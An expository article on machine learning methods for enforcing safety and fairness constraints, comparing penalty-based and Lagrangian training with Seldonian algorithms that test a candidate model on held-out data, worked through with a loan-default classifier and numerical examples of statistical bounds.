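# Empirically safe, guarantee-providing and practical machine learning methods for enforcing safety constraints

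## Safety constraints on learned models and the three kinds of method

A machine learning algorithm fits a model to data. The model is a rule that turns inputs into predictions or decisions. Most algorithms look for the model that performs best by a single measure, such as accuracy. A safety constraint also requires that some harm the model causes stay below a limit. The harm may be physical, as when an insulin pump lets a patient's blood sugar fall dangerously low, or social, as when a program that filters job applications rejects one group more often than another. Many algorithms take such a constraint into account, but they differ a good deal in how much assurance they give the user that the finished model obeys it.

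### A loan classifier

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. Each of its records of past applicants has a list of features X (savings, length of employment, size of the loan) and a label Y, which is 1 for a bad credit risk and 0 for a good one. A model θ takes a new applicant's features and outputs 1 or 0. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, part of an open-source toolkit's documentation, works through a similar task using real records of 1,000 people in Germany.

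"Positive" here means "bad risk", as in the tutorial. A false positive is therefore a person who would have repaid but whom the model marks as a bad risk, and who probably loses the loan as a result. Some authors instead use the label 1 for an approved application, so a false positive is a loan to someone who should not have had one.

The bank cares first about the loss, a number that gets smaller as the predictions get better. Here the loss can simply be the share of all applicants whom the model misjudges. A conventional algorithm searches for the θ with the smallest loss and stops there. Now the bank adds a limit: of the applicants who would repay, the model may wrongly flag no more than 20%. As a constraint function g, this reads

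g(θ) = E[θ(X) | Y = 0] − τ, with τ = 0.2.

E is an average, and the bar restricts it to applicants with Y = 0. Since θ(X) is always 0 or 1, this average is the share of good applicants whom the model flags, called the false-positive rate. The tolerance τ is the amount of harm the bank accepts. The model counts as safe when g(θ) ≤ 0, so it is safe with a false-positive rate of 17% (g = −0.03) but not with a rate of 26% (g = 0.06).

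Small changes to the formula produce other constraints. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) limits the false-positive rate among women by averaging only over cases with Y = 0 and S = female, where S is the applicant's sex. The bank needs S only to check the result, so the model can make predictions without it. The paper's general form is the average of any measurable quantity, under any condition, minus a tolerance. The same formula describes the insulin pump if the quantity is whether the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

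The average in g is over everybody who might apply, but the bank has only a sample. Suppose it sets aside 100 past applicants who repaid, and the model flags 17 of them. The measured rate is 17%, so the model looks safe. But a model whose true rate is 22% would flag 17 or fewer out of 100 about one time in seven. Measuring the rate on the training records is even less reliable, because the algorithm chose the model partly for how well it fits those records. The true loss is also unknown, so the algorithm has to use the measured loss.

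A sample carries information about future applicants only if the two are related. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each record comes from one fixed distribution, unaffected by the other records, and that future applicants come from that distribution too. A recession that changes who applies for loans breaks this assumption. Such a change is an example of distribution shift, which some newer methods try to allow for.

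### Safe models and safe algorithms

A trained model has one true false-positive rate, which is either above 20% or not, even if the bank doesn't know which. Strictly speaking, it is therefore odd to say "this model is safe with probability 95%". The probability comes from the training data, which is a random draw. If other people had walked into the bank last year, the algorithm would have received different data and returned a different model. If D is the data and a is the algorithm, then the trained model is a(D), which is random because D is random.

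Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) show this with simulated job applicants in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 applicants each from one known distribution, and fitted a straight line to each set to predict aptitude from résumé quality. The lines differed somewhat from set to set. The applicants belonged to two equally large groups, one with higher average aptitude. The harm was a gap between the groups in how much the line over-predicted aptitude. This gap averaged 0.67, on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3, and it favoured the group with the lower average aptitude.

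That result has little to do with which sample was drawn. Thomas and colleagues calculated the line that an infinite amount of data would produce, and its gap is also 0.67. The line that minimises squared error pulls predictions towards the middle, so they are too low for the stronger group and too high for the weaker one. The line would therefore exceed a limit of 0.1 on the gap with practically every training set, however large. So a model can be unsafe because of an unlucky sample or because the algorithm's objective conflicts with the constraint, and more data can fix only the first problem.

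A demand on the algorithm has to cover both. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, state it as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The formula requires the algorithm to return a safe model with probability at least 1 − δ, where the data D are the only source of randomness. The user chooses the failure probability δ. With δ = 0.05, if many banks each drew their own sample from the same population and ran the same algorithm, at most 5% would end up with an unsafe model in the long run. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet this requirement Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The formula is also used well beyond loans and job applications. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to training language models.

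Both τ and δ are small percentages of something going wrong, but τ is a percentage of applicants and δ is a percentage of training runs. The bank has declared it acceptable for a model to wrongly flag 20% of good applicants, for example, and that figure is τ. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey about control systems, calls the same pair "accuracy" and "confidence", terms from statistical learning theory.

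The guarantee is limited in two ways. First, it doesn't limit how bad the model can be in the 5% of runs where it may be unsafe, so the false-positive rate in those runs could be 21% or 60%. Second, it applies to all runs together, and the definition counts a run as safe if the algorithm returns no model because it cannot show that one is safe. An algorithm that returns a model in only one run out of ten, and an unsafe one in half of those, still satisfies δ = 0.05. Giguere and colleagues point out that an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the formula trivially, so they also measure how often theirs returns a usable one.

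*Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) explains that guarantees are probabilistic because g usually depends on averages that one can only estimate from finite data. Certainty is therefore impossible unless the designer makes strong assumptions about how the user will define harm. *AI Safety*, a University of Massachusetts introduction for general readers, says that an algorithm that required certainty could never act.

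Placing the requirement on the algorithm also shifts work from the user to the designer. In the conventional approach, the user must find settings that happen to produce a safe model. Under the formula above, the designer must prove something about the algorithm before any user brings data to it, and the user then specifies only g and δ. Thomas and colleagues regard this shift as the main attraction, because the people who apply machine learning in hospitals or banks are often not experts in it. They also acknowledge that the constraint covers only the harm the user wrote down, not harms the user never considered.

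### Three kinds of method

Empirically safe methods train a model towards meeting the constraint and then rely on tests to check that it does. They typically add a penalty for unwanted behaviour to the loss. The bank might try several sizes of penalty and keep a model whose measured false-positive rate is 15%. That model may well be safe, and the procedure may nearly always produce safe models, but nobody has stated a bound on how often the procedure fails. *ProSh* (2025) reports that traditional penalty-based methods in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to choose actions by trial and error, tend to converge towards safe behaviour but carry no formal guarantee.

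Guarantee-providing methods come with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the constraint holds always or with a stated probability. Some restrict the search to models the designer already knows are safe, which requires a lot of prior knowledge. Others test the trained model on fresh data and withhold it if the evidence that it satisfies the constraint is too weak. In both cases, the bank gets a guarantee it can rely on, provided the assumptions are true of its applicants.

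Practical methods here are guarantee-providing methods that an ordinary user can apply. A bank's compliance officer, for example, should be able to type in the bank's own definition of unfair treatment without working out which settings of a neural network satisfy it. The guarantee should also still hold if the mix of loan applicants changes somewhat after the model goes into use. Empirically safe and guarantee-providing methods can also overlap, since a method may train with a penalty and still prove something about the model it returns.

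### Where the division comes from

The division comes from Giguere's dissertation. Giguere acknowledges that algorithms with penalties can produce "empirically safe" models and contrasts them with algorithms that give high-confidence guarantees. Giguere then identifies two obstacles to making the guarantees useful in practice. Existing algorithms accepted too few definitions of harm, and their guarantees no longer held once the data after deployment differed from the training data.

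A year later, Giguere and colleagues grouped the existing algorithms in their experiments in a similar way. They placed Fairness Constraints, a method for training fair classifiers, among those without guarantees, and placed Seldonian algorithms and Fairlearn, a widely used fairness library, among those with guarantees. Yet both the dissertation and a 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues had described the method behind Fairlearn as lacking high-confidence guarantees. Giguere is an author of all three works, so the distinction is not settled even within one group of researchers.

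This taxonomy is not standard. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes three levels, but they are constraints that a method encourages, constraints that hold with probability p, and constraints that always hold. The middle level looks like the Seldonian formula, but p concerns whether a robot keeps to the constraint at each moment of operation, given noise in the system, whereas δ concerns the random sampling of the training data. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places constraints on a continuum from hard to soft instead of dividing them into kinds. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) groups algorithms by discipline and by the environment they assume. It deals with danger in the search itself, where trying out a bad candidate can break a machine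 or injure someone, a risk that does not arise when training a loan classifier on old records.

Terms also vary in meaning between papers. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) uses "probabilistic" for methods that make violations less likely but provide no guarantee, whereas in the Seldonian literature the guarantee is itself a probabilistic statement.

"Practical" causes the most confusion. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) uses it for algorithms built on deep neural networks, which may perform well after training but usually do not guarantee safety during it. The paper contrasts these with theoretical work that does guarantee safety during training, but often requires strong assumptions or performs less well in complex settings. This is nearly the reverse of Giguere's usage. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement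 Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses the word in a third way, for a "practical recipe" that an engineer can build and that keeps its formal guarantee as long as the filter that blocks unsafe actions is perfect.

### Three questions for any method

Because these labels are loose, it helps to ask what assurance each method provides, which definitions of safety it can enforce, and what assumptions it requires.

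An algorithm can satisfy one safety guarantee and fail another that sounds similar. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average harm, where the average is also taken over the data used to calibrate the system. Suppose an algorithm returns a model with a false-positive rate of 10% on half of all draws of that data and one with a rate of 28% on the other half. The average rate is 19%, which meets a limit of "20% on average", but under the Seldonian formula the algorithm fails half the time, because 28% exceeds the limit.

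Some guarantees apply to only one definition of safety. Thomas and colleagues mention earlier reinforcement learning methods that guarantee, with high probability, that the new model performs no worse than the old one. This guarantee does not help when the harm is something other than poor performance. The loan constraint above is simple because it limits one average. A rule that one group's approval rate must be at least 80% of another's involves a ratio of two averages, which many methods cannot handle.

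Guarantees often fail in practice because their assumptions don't hold. Some methods require the user to know the exact distribution of the data, which a bank does not. Others assume training conditions that engineers do not meet in practice. For example, the proofs in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) require a minimum number of trial runs and sufficiently small training steps. The paper's experiments on humanoid and flying robots met neither condition, and standard shortcuts in the training code introduced errors for which the paper gives no tight bound. The robots still behaved more safely than the guarantee required, but this is only empirical evidence of safety.

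## Empirically safe methods, which train towards a constraint and then check

According to *CG4AI* (2026), a paper on training models under constraints, the most common way to make a model respect a limit is to add a penalty to the training objective. Variants of this method differ mainly in how they set the size of the penalty.

### A fixed penalty

Giguere writes the simplest variant as one quantity to maximise:

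Accuracy(θ) − λ g(θ).

The user picks the weight λ ≥ 0 before training. For the bank's loan classifier, g(θ) is the false-positive rate minus 0.2. To lower the false-positive rate by one percentage point, the algorithm will give up to one percentage point of accuracy if λ = 1, and up to ten if λ = 10.

The bank's limit, τ, does not affect which model comes out best in this trade. Multiplying out −λ g(θ) turns τ into a constant, λτ, which is the same for every model. A bank with a limit of 5% and a bank with a limit of 20% would therefore get the same model from the same λ. Each has to find, by trial and error, the λ that produces a model at its own limit.

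Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show how awkward this search can be. They trained a classifier to be as accurate as possible while giving class "0" an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values of the coefficient, spread over six orders of magnitude. With the 14 smallest, the average stayed near 50%, reaching only 54% at a coefficient of 1. With the six largest, it overshot to 75% or more. Of the values that met the requirement, the one that came closest to the limit gave an accuracy of 74%, while a model right at the limit could reach 84%. A finer search just above 1 might well have found a suitable value, as they acknowledge, but every attempt is a full training run. In another example, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, a systematic search took seven runs.

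Sometimes no value of the penalty weight λ works. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a toy problem, which is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where the cosine is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x instead. This curve bulges upwards in the middle for any λ, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. With λ below 1 that point is π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. With λ above 1 it is 0, where the sine is well within the limit but the cosine is 1, higher than necessary. In convex problems, where the loss and the constraint are both bowl-shaped, a correct λ does exist under mild conditions, but the user rarely knows it in advance, and neural networks rarely give convex problems.

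Ramirez and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty makes it easy to relax the requirement without anyone noticing. Lowering λ looks like routine tuning, whereas raising the limit from 20% to 25% is a visible decision that someone can challenge. Their criticism does not apply to penalties on only the excess over the limit, such as λ · max(0, g(θ)), because these keep τ in the objective.

### Lagrangian training

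Lagrangian training keeps the penalty but adjusts λ as it goes along. It alternates between two updates:

1. Change θ slightly so as to reduce loss(θ) + λ g(θ), holding λ fixed.
2. Replace λ by max(0, λ + η g(θ)), where η is a step size.

Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 10, and the model's false-positive rate on the training records is 26%. Then g is 0.06 and λ rises to 0.6. If the next update to θ lowers the rate to 23%, λ rises again, to 0.9. It falls only once the rate is below the 20% limit. If all goes well, the process settles where the penalty is just strong enough to hold the rate at the limit. If the model would meet the limit without the penalty, λ goes to 0 and the constraint has no effect.

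The step size affects how fast training reaches the target and whether it settles, but not the target itself. In the classification task of Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the 70% target, with an accuracy of 84%. The other five were so small that λ could not grow enough in the time allowed. Runs took about 5% longer than with a fixed penalty, and less than 2% longer in the task with the half-empty network.

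A false-positive rate is based on a count of predictions, so a tiny change in θ usually leaves it unchanged and the update of θ has no slope to follow. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses two versions of the constraint. The update of θ uses a smooth upper bound on the rate, while the update of λ uses the rate itself. Lagrangian training can then handle almost any g that the user can estimate from data and approximate with a differentiable function.

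*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls alternating the two updates the standard scheme in constrained deep learning. The scheme's main weakness is instability. On the sine problem the plain version never settles, although a damped version found the right answer at every limit that Ramirez and colleagues tested. With large networks, engineers usually estimate the constraint from small batches of data, so λ follows a noisy signal and may oscillate. Damping helps, but it adds settings that need tuning.

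*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which trains a detector to find statements that language models fabricate, needs only one extra number per constraint. When there are too many constraints for this, a second neural network can produce the values of λ. According to *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, if this network is too simple, training in effect enforces averages of the constraints instead of each one.

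In reinforcement learning, g is usually the average total cost that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) incurs over time, minus a limit. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) compares the constraints that different algorithms accept. Lagrangian algorithms can limit the average cost, its variance, or the average over the worst cases, but they do not keep the system safe while it learns, because λ grows only in response to violations. Interior-point methods add the logarithm of the gap between the cost and its limit to the objective. This term falls sharply as the cost nears the limit, which keeps the policy within the limit during training as long as the cost estimates are right. The existing interior-point method could limit only average costs, and the paper extends it to the other kinds of constraint.

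### Pareto frontiers

A bank that has not settled on a limit can ask for a range of models. Multi-objective methods treat accuracy and harm as separate goals and return the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. The bank might receive one model with an error rate of 24% and a false-positive rate of 30%, another with 26% and 19%, and a third with 29% and 10%. It can then see how much each reduction in false positives raises the error rate.

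Some methods trace the frontier by running a fixed penalty with many values of λ. This can miss models, because a weighted sum reaches only the parts of the frontier that bulge towards the corner of low error and low harm. Setting a limit on one goal and optimising the other reaches the remaining parts as well. Giguere's objection applies however one computes the frontier. The bank still has to choose a model from it, and lying on the frontier is no evidence that a model is safe, since figures such as the second model's 19% in the example are only measurements.

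### Covariance in place of the 80% rule

Another technique replaces a constraint that is hard to optimise with one that is easy. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to train classifiers that satisfy the 80% rule for approval rates, which is used in US employment law. The rule is hard to optimise directly because the ratio of the two groups' rates is not convex in θ, and is flat wherever a small shift of the decision boundary moves nobody across it.

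They constrained a covariance instead. A linear classifier gives each person i with features xᵢ a score θᵀxᵢ and makes a favourable decision if the score is at least 0. Let zᵢ be 1 or 0 depending on the person's group, and let z̄ be the average of zᵢ over all N people. The constraint is

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θᵀxᵢ ≤ c.

The sum is far from zero when one group tends to score higher than the other. Because the sum is linear in θ, the problem is convex if the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, and a standard solver finds the best θ. The user chooses c, and a smaller c should bring the two groups' rates closer together.

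Zafar and colleagues tried this on census records of 45,222 people and marketing records of 41,188 bank customers. A smaller c gave a more equal ratio, often with a small loss of accuracy. The results were about as good as those of an earlier penalised version of logistic regression, but that method needed to know each person's group when making decisions. On the bank data, the classifiers equalised the rates by rejecting members of the favoured group, without accepting anyone new from the other group.

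The paper acknowledges that the link between c and the 80% rule was only observed in experiments. The link can fail because the covariance is zero whenever both groups have the same average score, even if their acceptance rates differ. Suppose everyone in group A scores +1, while half of group B scores −1 and the other half +3. Both averages are +1, so the covariance is zero, yet the classifier accepts all of group A and only half of group B. Two groups can also have equal acceptance rates and different average scores, so the paper is wrong to assert that equal rates make the covariance vanish in large samples. Even a proof that the covariance is small would therefore not show that the classifier satisfies the 80% rule, and the user has to check the acceptance rates directly.

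### The case for these methods

This is good enough for many users, and it has several advantages. Every record can go into training, except those kept back for a final check. The algorithm always returns a model, which matters to a lender or hospital that has to make decisions next week. The user can state nearly any requirement. The methods also work at scale, and Ramirez and colleagues list uses on large image classifiers, on fairness across 100 subgroups and on safety limits for language models. They add that if λ never stops growing, this is a useful warning that the model may be unable to meet the constraint. They also accept that a plain penalty is more natural for harms the user only wants to discourage.

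Cotter and colleagues tested constrained training by training classifiers on four datasets, with several constraints on each. For the Communities and Crime data, the constraints required the false-positive rate in each of eight groups of communities to be no higher than the overall rate. The table gives the worst violation, averaged over 100 runs. Positive numbers mean the model broke a constraint.

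| Dataset and model | No constraint, new data | Constrained, training data | Constrained, new data | Constrained with separate data for λ, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, linear | 0.300 | 0 | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Business Entity Resolution, lattice | 0.278 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.075 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.046 | −0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 |

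On the first three datasets, ordinary constrained training removed most of the violation, but models that met the constraints on the training data slightly violated them on new data.

### At the edge of the constraint

This is expected when tightening the constraint reduces accuracy. The algorithm gains accuracy by allowing as many false positives as the 20% limit permits, so it stops at a model whose measured false-positive rate is 20% rather than 15%. Chance then determines whether the true rate is above or below 20%.

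In the simplest case, the bank already has a formula for scoring risk, and the algorithm chooses only the cut-off above which the bank rejects an applicant. With 1,000 good applicants in the sample, it picks the cut-off that rejects exactly 200 of them. Across many such samples, the true false-positive rate at the chosen cut-off varies around 20% with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. It exceeds 20% in roughly half of the samples, whereas a bank that asked for δ = 0.05 would tolerate this in only one in twenty.

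More data makes the violations smaller but hardly less frequent. With 100,000 good applicants, the standard deviation is only 0.13 percentage points, yet the true rate still exceeds 20% about half the time. Many banks would not care about a rate of 20.1%, but it matters for what one can prove, because a bound on the size of a violation does not guarantee that the constraint holds.

A flexible model will usually do worse than half, because the algorithm also chose it for how well it fits these particular records. For example, the neural network that predicts whether defendants in the COMPAS data will reoffend had a violation of only 0.004 on the training data even without constraints, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct. Adding the penalty reduced the violation on new data only from 0.046 to 0.038.

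Repeated tuning similarly makes the final check less reliable. Suppose the bank's models all have a true false-positive rate of 22%, and it tests each on 1,000 good applicants. Each model has about a one in fifteen chance of scoring 20% or less. If the bank keeps adjusting λ and retesting until a model passes, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is about a half, assuming the test errors are independent. Reusing the same test records makes the errors less independent, which changes the exact figure, but the bank would still be choosing a model that passed by luck. Training towards 18% would be a sensible way to leave a margin, but the size of that margin is a guess until someone works out how large it has to be for this amount of data and this many attempts.

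### Bounds on the size of the violation

Learning theory provides bounds for constrained training. Cotter and colleagues obtained theirs by modifying Lagrangian training to update the model parameters θ on one half of the data and the multiplier λ on the other. Ordinary Lagrangian training updates both on the same records, so a model with many parameters can satisfy the constraint by overfitting those records, after which λ stops rising. With the split, λ responds to violations on records that the model has not been fitted to.

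As the last column of the table shows, the violation on new data shrank or disappeared on three of the four datasets and barely changed on Business Entity Resolution. Accuracy fell because θ is trained on only half the records. On Communities and Crime, the error rate rose from 17.3% to 19.9%. A reader also can't tell from an average violation of −0.008 how many of the 100 runs ended with a positive violation.

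In the theory, with probability at least 1 − δ, the violation on new data exceeds the violation on the second half of the data by less than

√[(m ln(10/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / (2n)],

where m is the number of constraints, n is the number of records in that half and ε is the precision of the optimisation. This version assumes that the loss and constraint values are at most 1 in size and that each constraint's values span a range of at most 1. The number of parameters in the model does not appear, because the second half of the data influences the model only through λ, which is a short list of numbers. With one constraint, 1,000 records, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 7 percentage points. A measured rate of 20% is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 27%. The proofs also need either a subroutine that finds a nearly optimal model for every λ or a strongly convex loss. Neural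 networks satisfy neither condition in general, and the algorithms in the experiments were simplified versions without a proof.

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, asked a more basic question: does a constraint make learning harder? They call a class of models learnable under constraints if, given enough data, an algorithm can return a model that with probability 1 − δ has a loss within ε of the best achievable and exceeds each average limit by no more than ε. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) still uses this definition. Their theorem says that every class that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, and that the number of records needed grows in the same way:

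N ≥ C (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. A linear classifier with 24 features has d = 25. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 280,000 × C records. If d is a million, as it might be for a neural network, the formula requires ten billion × C records.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm solves the constrained problem exactly on the sample, but with neural networks even finding a θ that meets the constraint may be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore also analyse a Lagrangian version. The result about the constraint still holds for this version, but it may lose some accuracy, depending on how rich the class of models is. No comparable result exists for a fixed penalty, because standard theory bounds only the sum of loss and penalty on new data, and g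 can be high even when that sum is low. *CG4AI* mentions later work by Elenter and colleagues showing that the intermediate models from Lagrangian training can come close to meeting the constraint when the network has far more parameters than it needs.

The bound of Cotter and colleagues doesn't get worse for larger models, but it applies to a random mixture of models and leaves less data for training. Chamon and Ribeiro's result covers a single model and uses all the data, but it becomes very weak for flexible models. Both results have roughly the form Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where the Seldonian formula has 0 in place of ε. A user could obtain the Seldonian guarantee by training with the threshold τ − ε instead of τ, provided that ε is known and small enough that a useful model can still meet the stricter threshold.

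### Does the reductions method carry a guarantee?

This difference explains the dispute over Fairlearn. The library's method comes from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). The method turns fair classification into a series of ordinary classification problems, so it works with any learning algorithm that accepts a separate penalty for each possible mistake.

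Suppose the bank wants the share of women flagged as bad risks to be within 5 percentage points of the share of all applicants flagged, and likewise for men. The method starts from a Lagrangian with a multiplier λ for each constraint. If the current model flags too many women, the corresponding λ rises, which raises the penalty for flagging a woman and lowers the penalty for flagging a man. The method then runs the ordinary learning algorithm again with these penalties. It repeats this many times and returns a mixture of all the resulting classifiers, which picks one at random for each applicant. Two identical applicants may therefore receive different decisions. To avoid this, the bank can try a grid of values for λ and select a single classifier. This is practical with two groups, but with four groups the grid has three dimensions for the rule in this example and six for a stricter rule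 that compares error rates.

The method accepts only constraints that are linear in conditional averages. This rules out calibration, for example, because calibration conditions on the model's own predictions. Agarwal and colleagues say, without giving details, that their form of constraint covers treatment equality, which compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups, but Giguere says that it does not.

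For constraints like the bank's, their theorem says that, with a stated probability, the true gap between a group's rate and the overall rate satisfies

gap ≤ c + (1 + 2ν)/B + (a term that usually shrinks like 1/√n).

Here c is the gap the user allows, n is the number of training records from the group, B is a cap on the sum of the λs, and ν measures how far the procedure is from convergence. More computing time can make the middle term arbitrarily small. The last term comes from sampling, and only more data can reduce it. Four times as many records from the group cut it roughly in half.

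The theorem holds with high probability, but it bounds the size of the violation. Giguere's dissertation judges the method by the Seldonian formula, which requires a gap of at most c, and by that standard the method has no high-confidence guarantee. In 2022, Giguere and colleagues were instead asking whether fairness guarantees survive a change in the population. For that purpose, it was probably natural to group together all methods with a probabilistic theorem that assumes an unchanged population. Both descriptions are defensible, but they refer to different guarantees.

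The reductions method loosens the constraint on the sample so that a classifier that is truly fair but looks slightly unfair on the sample remains eligible. This favours the stricter reading, because a cautious algorithm would tighten the constraint to allow for sampling error. For 1,000 records divided equally between two groups and a total failure probability of 5%, the theorem's assumptions imply loosening the constraint by at least 28 percentage points, even for the simplest class of models. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues instead tried settings between 0.001 and 0.1 and measured the gap on test data, where the method matched or beat the alternatives in most comparisons. The theorem places the method among those with guarantees if a bounded violation counts as a guarantee, but with hand-picked settings like these the method is empirically safe.

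## Guarantees from a statistical test on held-out data

A bank that wants to keep its false-positive rate below a limit can aim for a stricter limit during training, but it needs to know how much stricter. The Seldonian framework determines this with a statistical test on records not used in training. Thomas and colleagues described the framework in a 2017 preprint and published it in *Science* in 2019.

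The framework asks the designer to look for the best algorithm a, not the best model:

maximise f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for each constraint i.

The function f(a) measures how useful the algorithm's models are, such as by their accuracy. Finding the algorithm with the highest f is generally intractable, so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it meets every constraint, whatever its f. The designer must also give the user a way to enter g. In the simplest version, the user supplies a function that turns each record into an unbiased estimate of g (one that is right on average). For the bank, this function returns 1 − τ if the model flags a good applicant and −τ if it doesn't.

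### Split, train, test

Many different algorithms could meet the condition, and UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial, warns against thinking that there is only one. Still, most published ones share a design. Suppose the bank has lowered its limit to 10% and accepts a failure probability of 5%, so τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the records D into candidate data D₁ and safety data D₂.
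2. Use D₁ to train a single model, the candidate θc.
3. Run θc on D₂ and compute a high-confidence upper bound U on g(θc).
4. If U ≤ 0, return θc. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

A refusal counts as safe because Giguere and later authors define g(NSF) as 0. The 2017 preprint has g(NSF) > 0, which would make every refusal unsafe. This must be an error, since the same passage says that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian.

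A short proof shows that this design meets the condition. For any fixed D₁, the candidate is also fixed. The safety data are a fresh sample that had no influence on the candidate, so an ordinary statistical bound gives Pr(g(θc) > U) ≤ δ. If the candidate is safe, the algorithm cannot return an unsafe model, whatever the test result. If the candidate is unsafe, then g(θc) > 0, and the algorithm returns it only when U ≤ 0. This requires U < g(θc), which means the bound has failed, and that happens with probability at most δ. Since this holds for every D₁, it also holds on average over D₁, so Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ δ.

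The argument holds regardless of how step 2 works. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) makes this point about a related algorithm. The candidate can come from Lagrangian training, a neural network that nobody understands, or a guess. Poor training leads to more refusals or less accurate models but does not raise the failure probability above δ.

### Three ways to compute the bound

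The bank's limit concerns applicants who would repay, so only those applicants count in the safety data. Let n be their number and p̂ the share of them that the candidate flags. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

U = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) − τ.

It requires only that the records are independent and the values lie between 0 and 1. If the values instead span a range of width b, as with losses in euros, the square root is multiplied by b.

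With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039. The bank can accept a candidate only if it flags at most 61 of the 1,000 good applicants, since 6.1% plus 3.9 percentage points is just within the 10% limit. With n = 100, the square root is 0.122, which exceeds the limit by itself, so no model can pass, even one that flags nobody. The bank needs at least 150 good applicants for such a model to pass.

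Hoeffding's margin is this wide because it has to cover the most spread-out distribution possible, in which half the values are 0 and half are 1. Flags at a rate near 10% vary much less. With 1,000 cases, a model whose true rate is just above 10% passes less than once in 10,000 runs, although the bank was willing to accept once in 20. The wide margin also means that an acceptable model with a true rate of 7% passes only about 15% of the time.

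Student's t-test uses the spread in the data instead:

U = p̂ + t · σ̂/√n − τ.

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the flags (each 0 or 1) in the sample, and t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for n = 1,000. Suppose the candidate flags 85 of the 1,000. Then σ̂ is 0.279 and the margin is 1.45 percentage points, so the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 9.95% and the model narrowly passes. With Hoeffding's bound, the upper bound for the same result is 12.4%, so the model would fail.

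The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, this is approximately true for large samples, but it is never exactly true of a count. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm that uses a t-test bound quasi-Seldonian, meaning that its failure probability is at most roughly δ. They argue that Hoeffding's bound often needs an impractical amount of data, and that scientists rely on the t-test even in high-risk medical research. They also ask designers to state their assumptions, as the loan tutorial of the Seldonian Toolkit does when it describes its algorithms as technically quasi-Seldonian.

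When a harm either happens or doesn't, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit bounds its rate without approximation. The number of flagged applicants follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The limit is the largest true rate at which a count as low as the one observed, or lower, has probability at least δ. If k of n applicants are flagged, the limit is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, a one-sided version of the formula in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the corresponding lower limit is valid for every sample size and true rate, and counting unflagged applicants instead gives the same result for the upper limit. The limit is slightly conservative because counts are whole numbers.

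For 85 flags in 1,000, the exact limit is about 10.1%, so the model that passed the t-test fails the exact test. The table gives the most flags a model can have and still pass each test when τ = 10% and δ = 5%. The last column gives the probability that the t-test passes a model whose true rate is just above 10%.

| Good applicants in the safety data | Hoeffding | Exact binomial | t-test | t-test passes a model just over the limit |
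|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none can pass | 4 | 6 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 84 | 85 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 877 | 950 | 951 | 5% |

With 10,000 cases, the t-test and the exact test are practically the same. With 100, the t-test allows two more flags than the exact test, and its failure probability is more than twice what the bank asked for. So a bank gains little from the t-test when the harm is yes-or-no.

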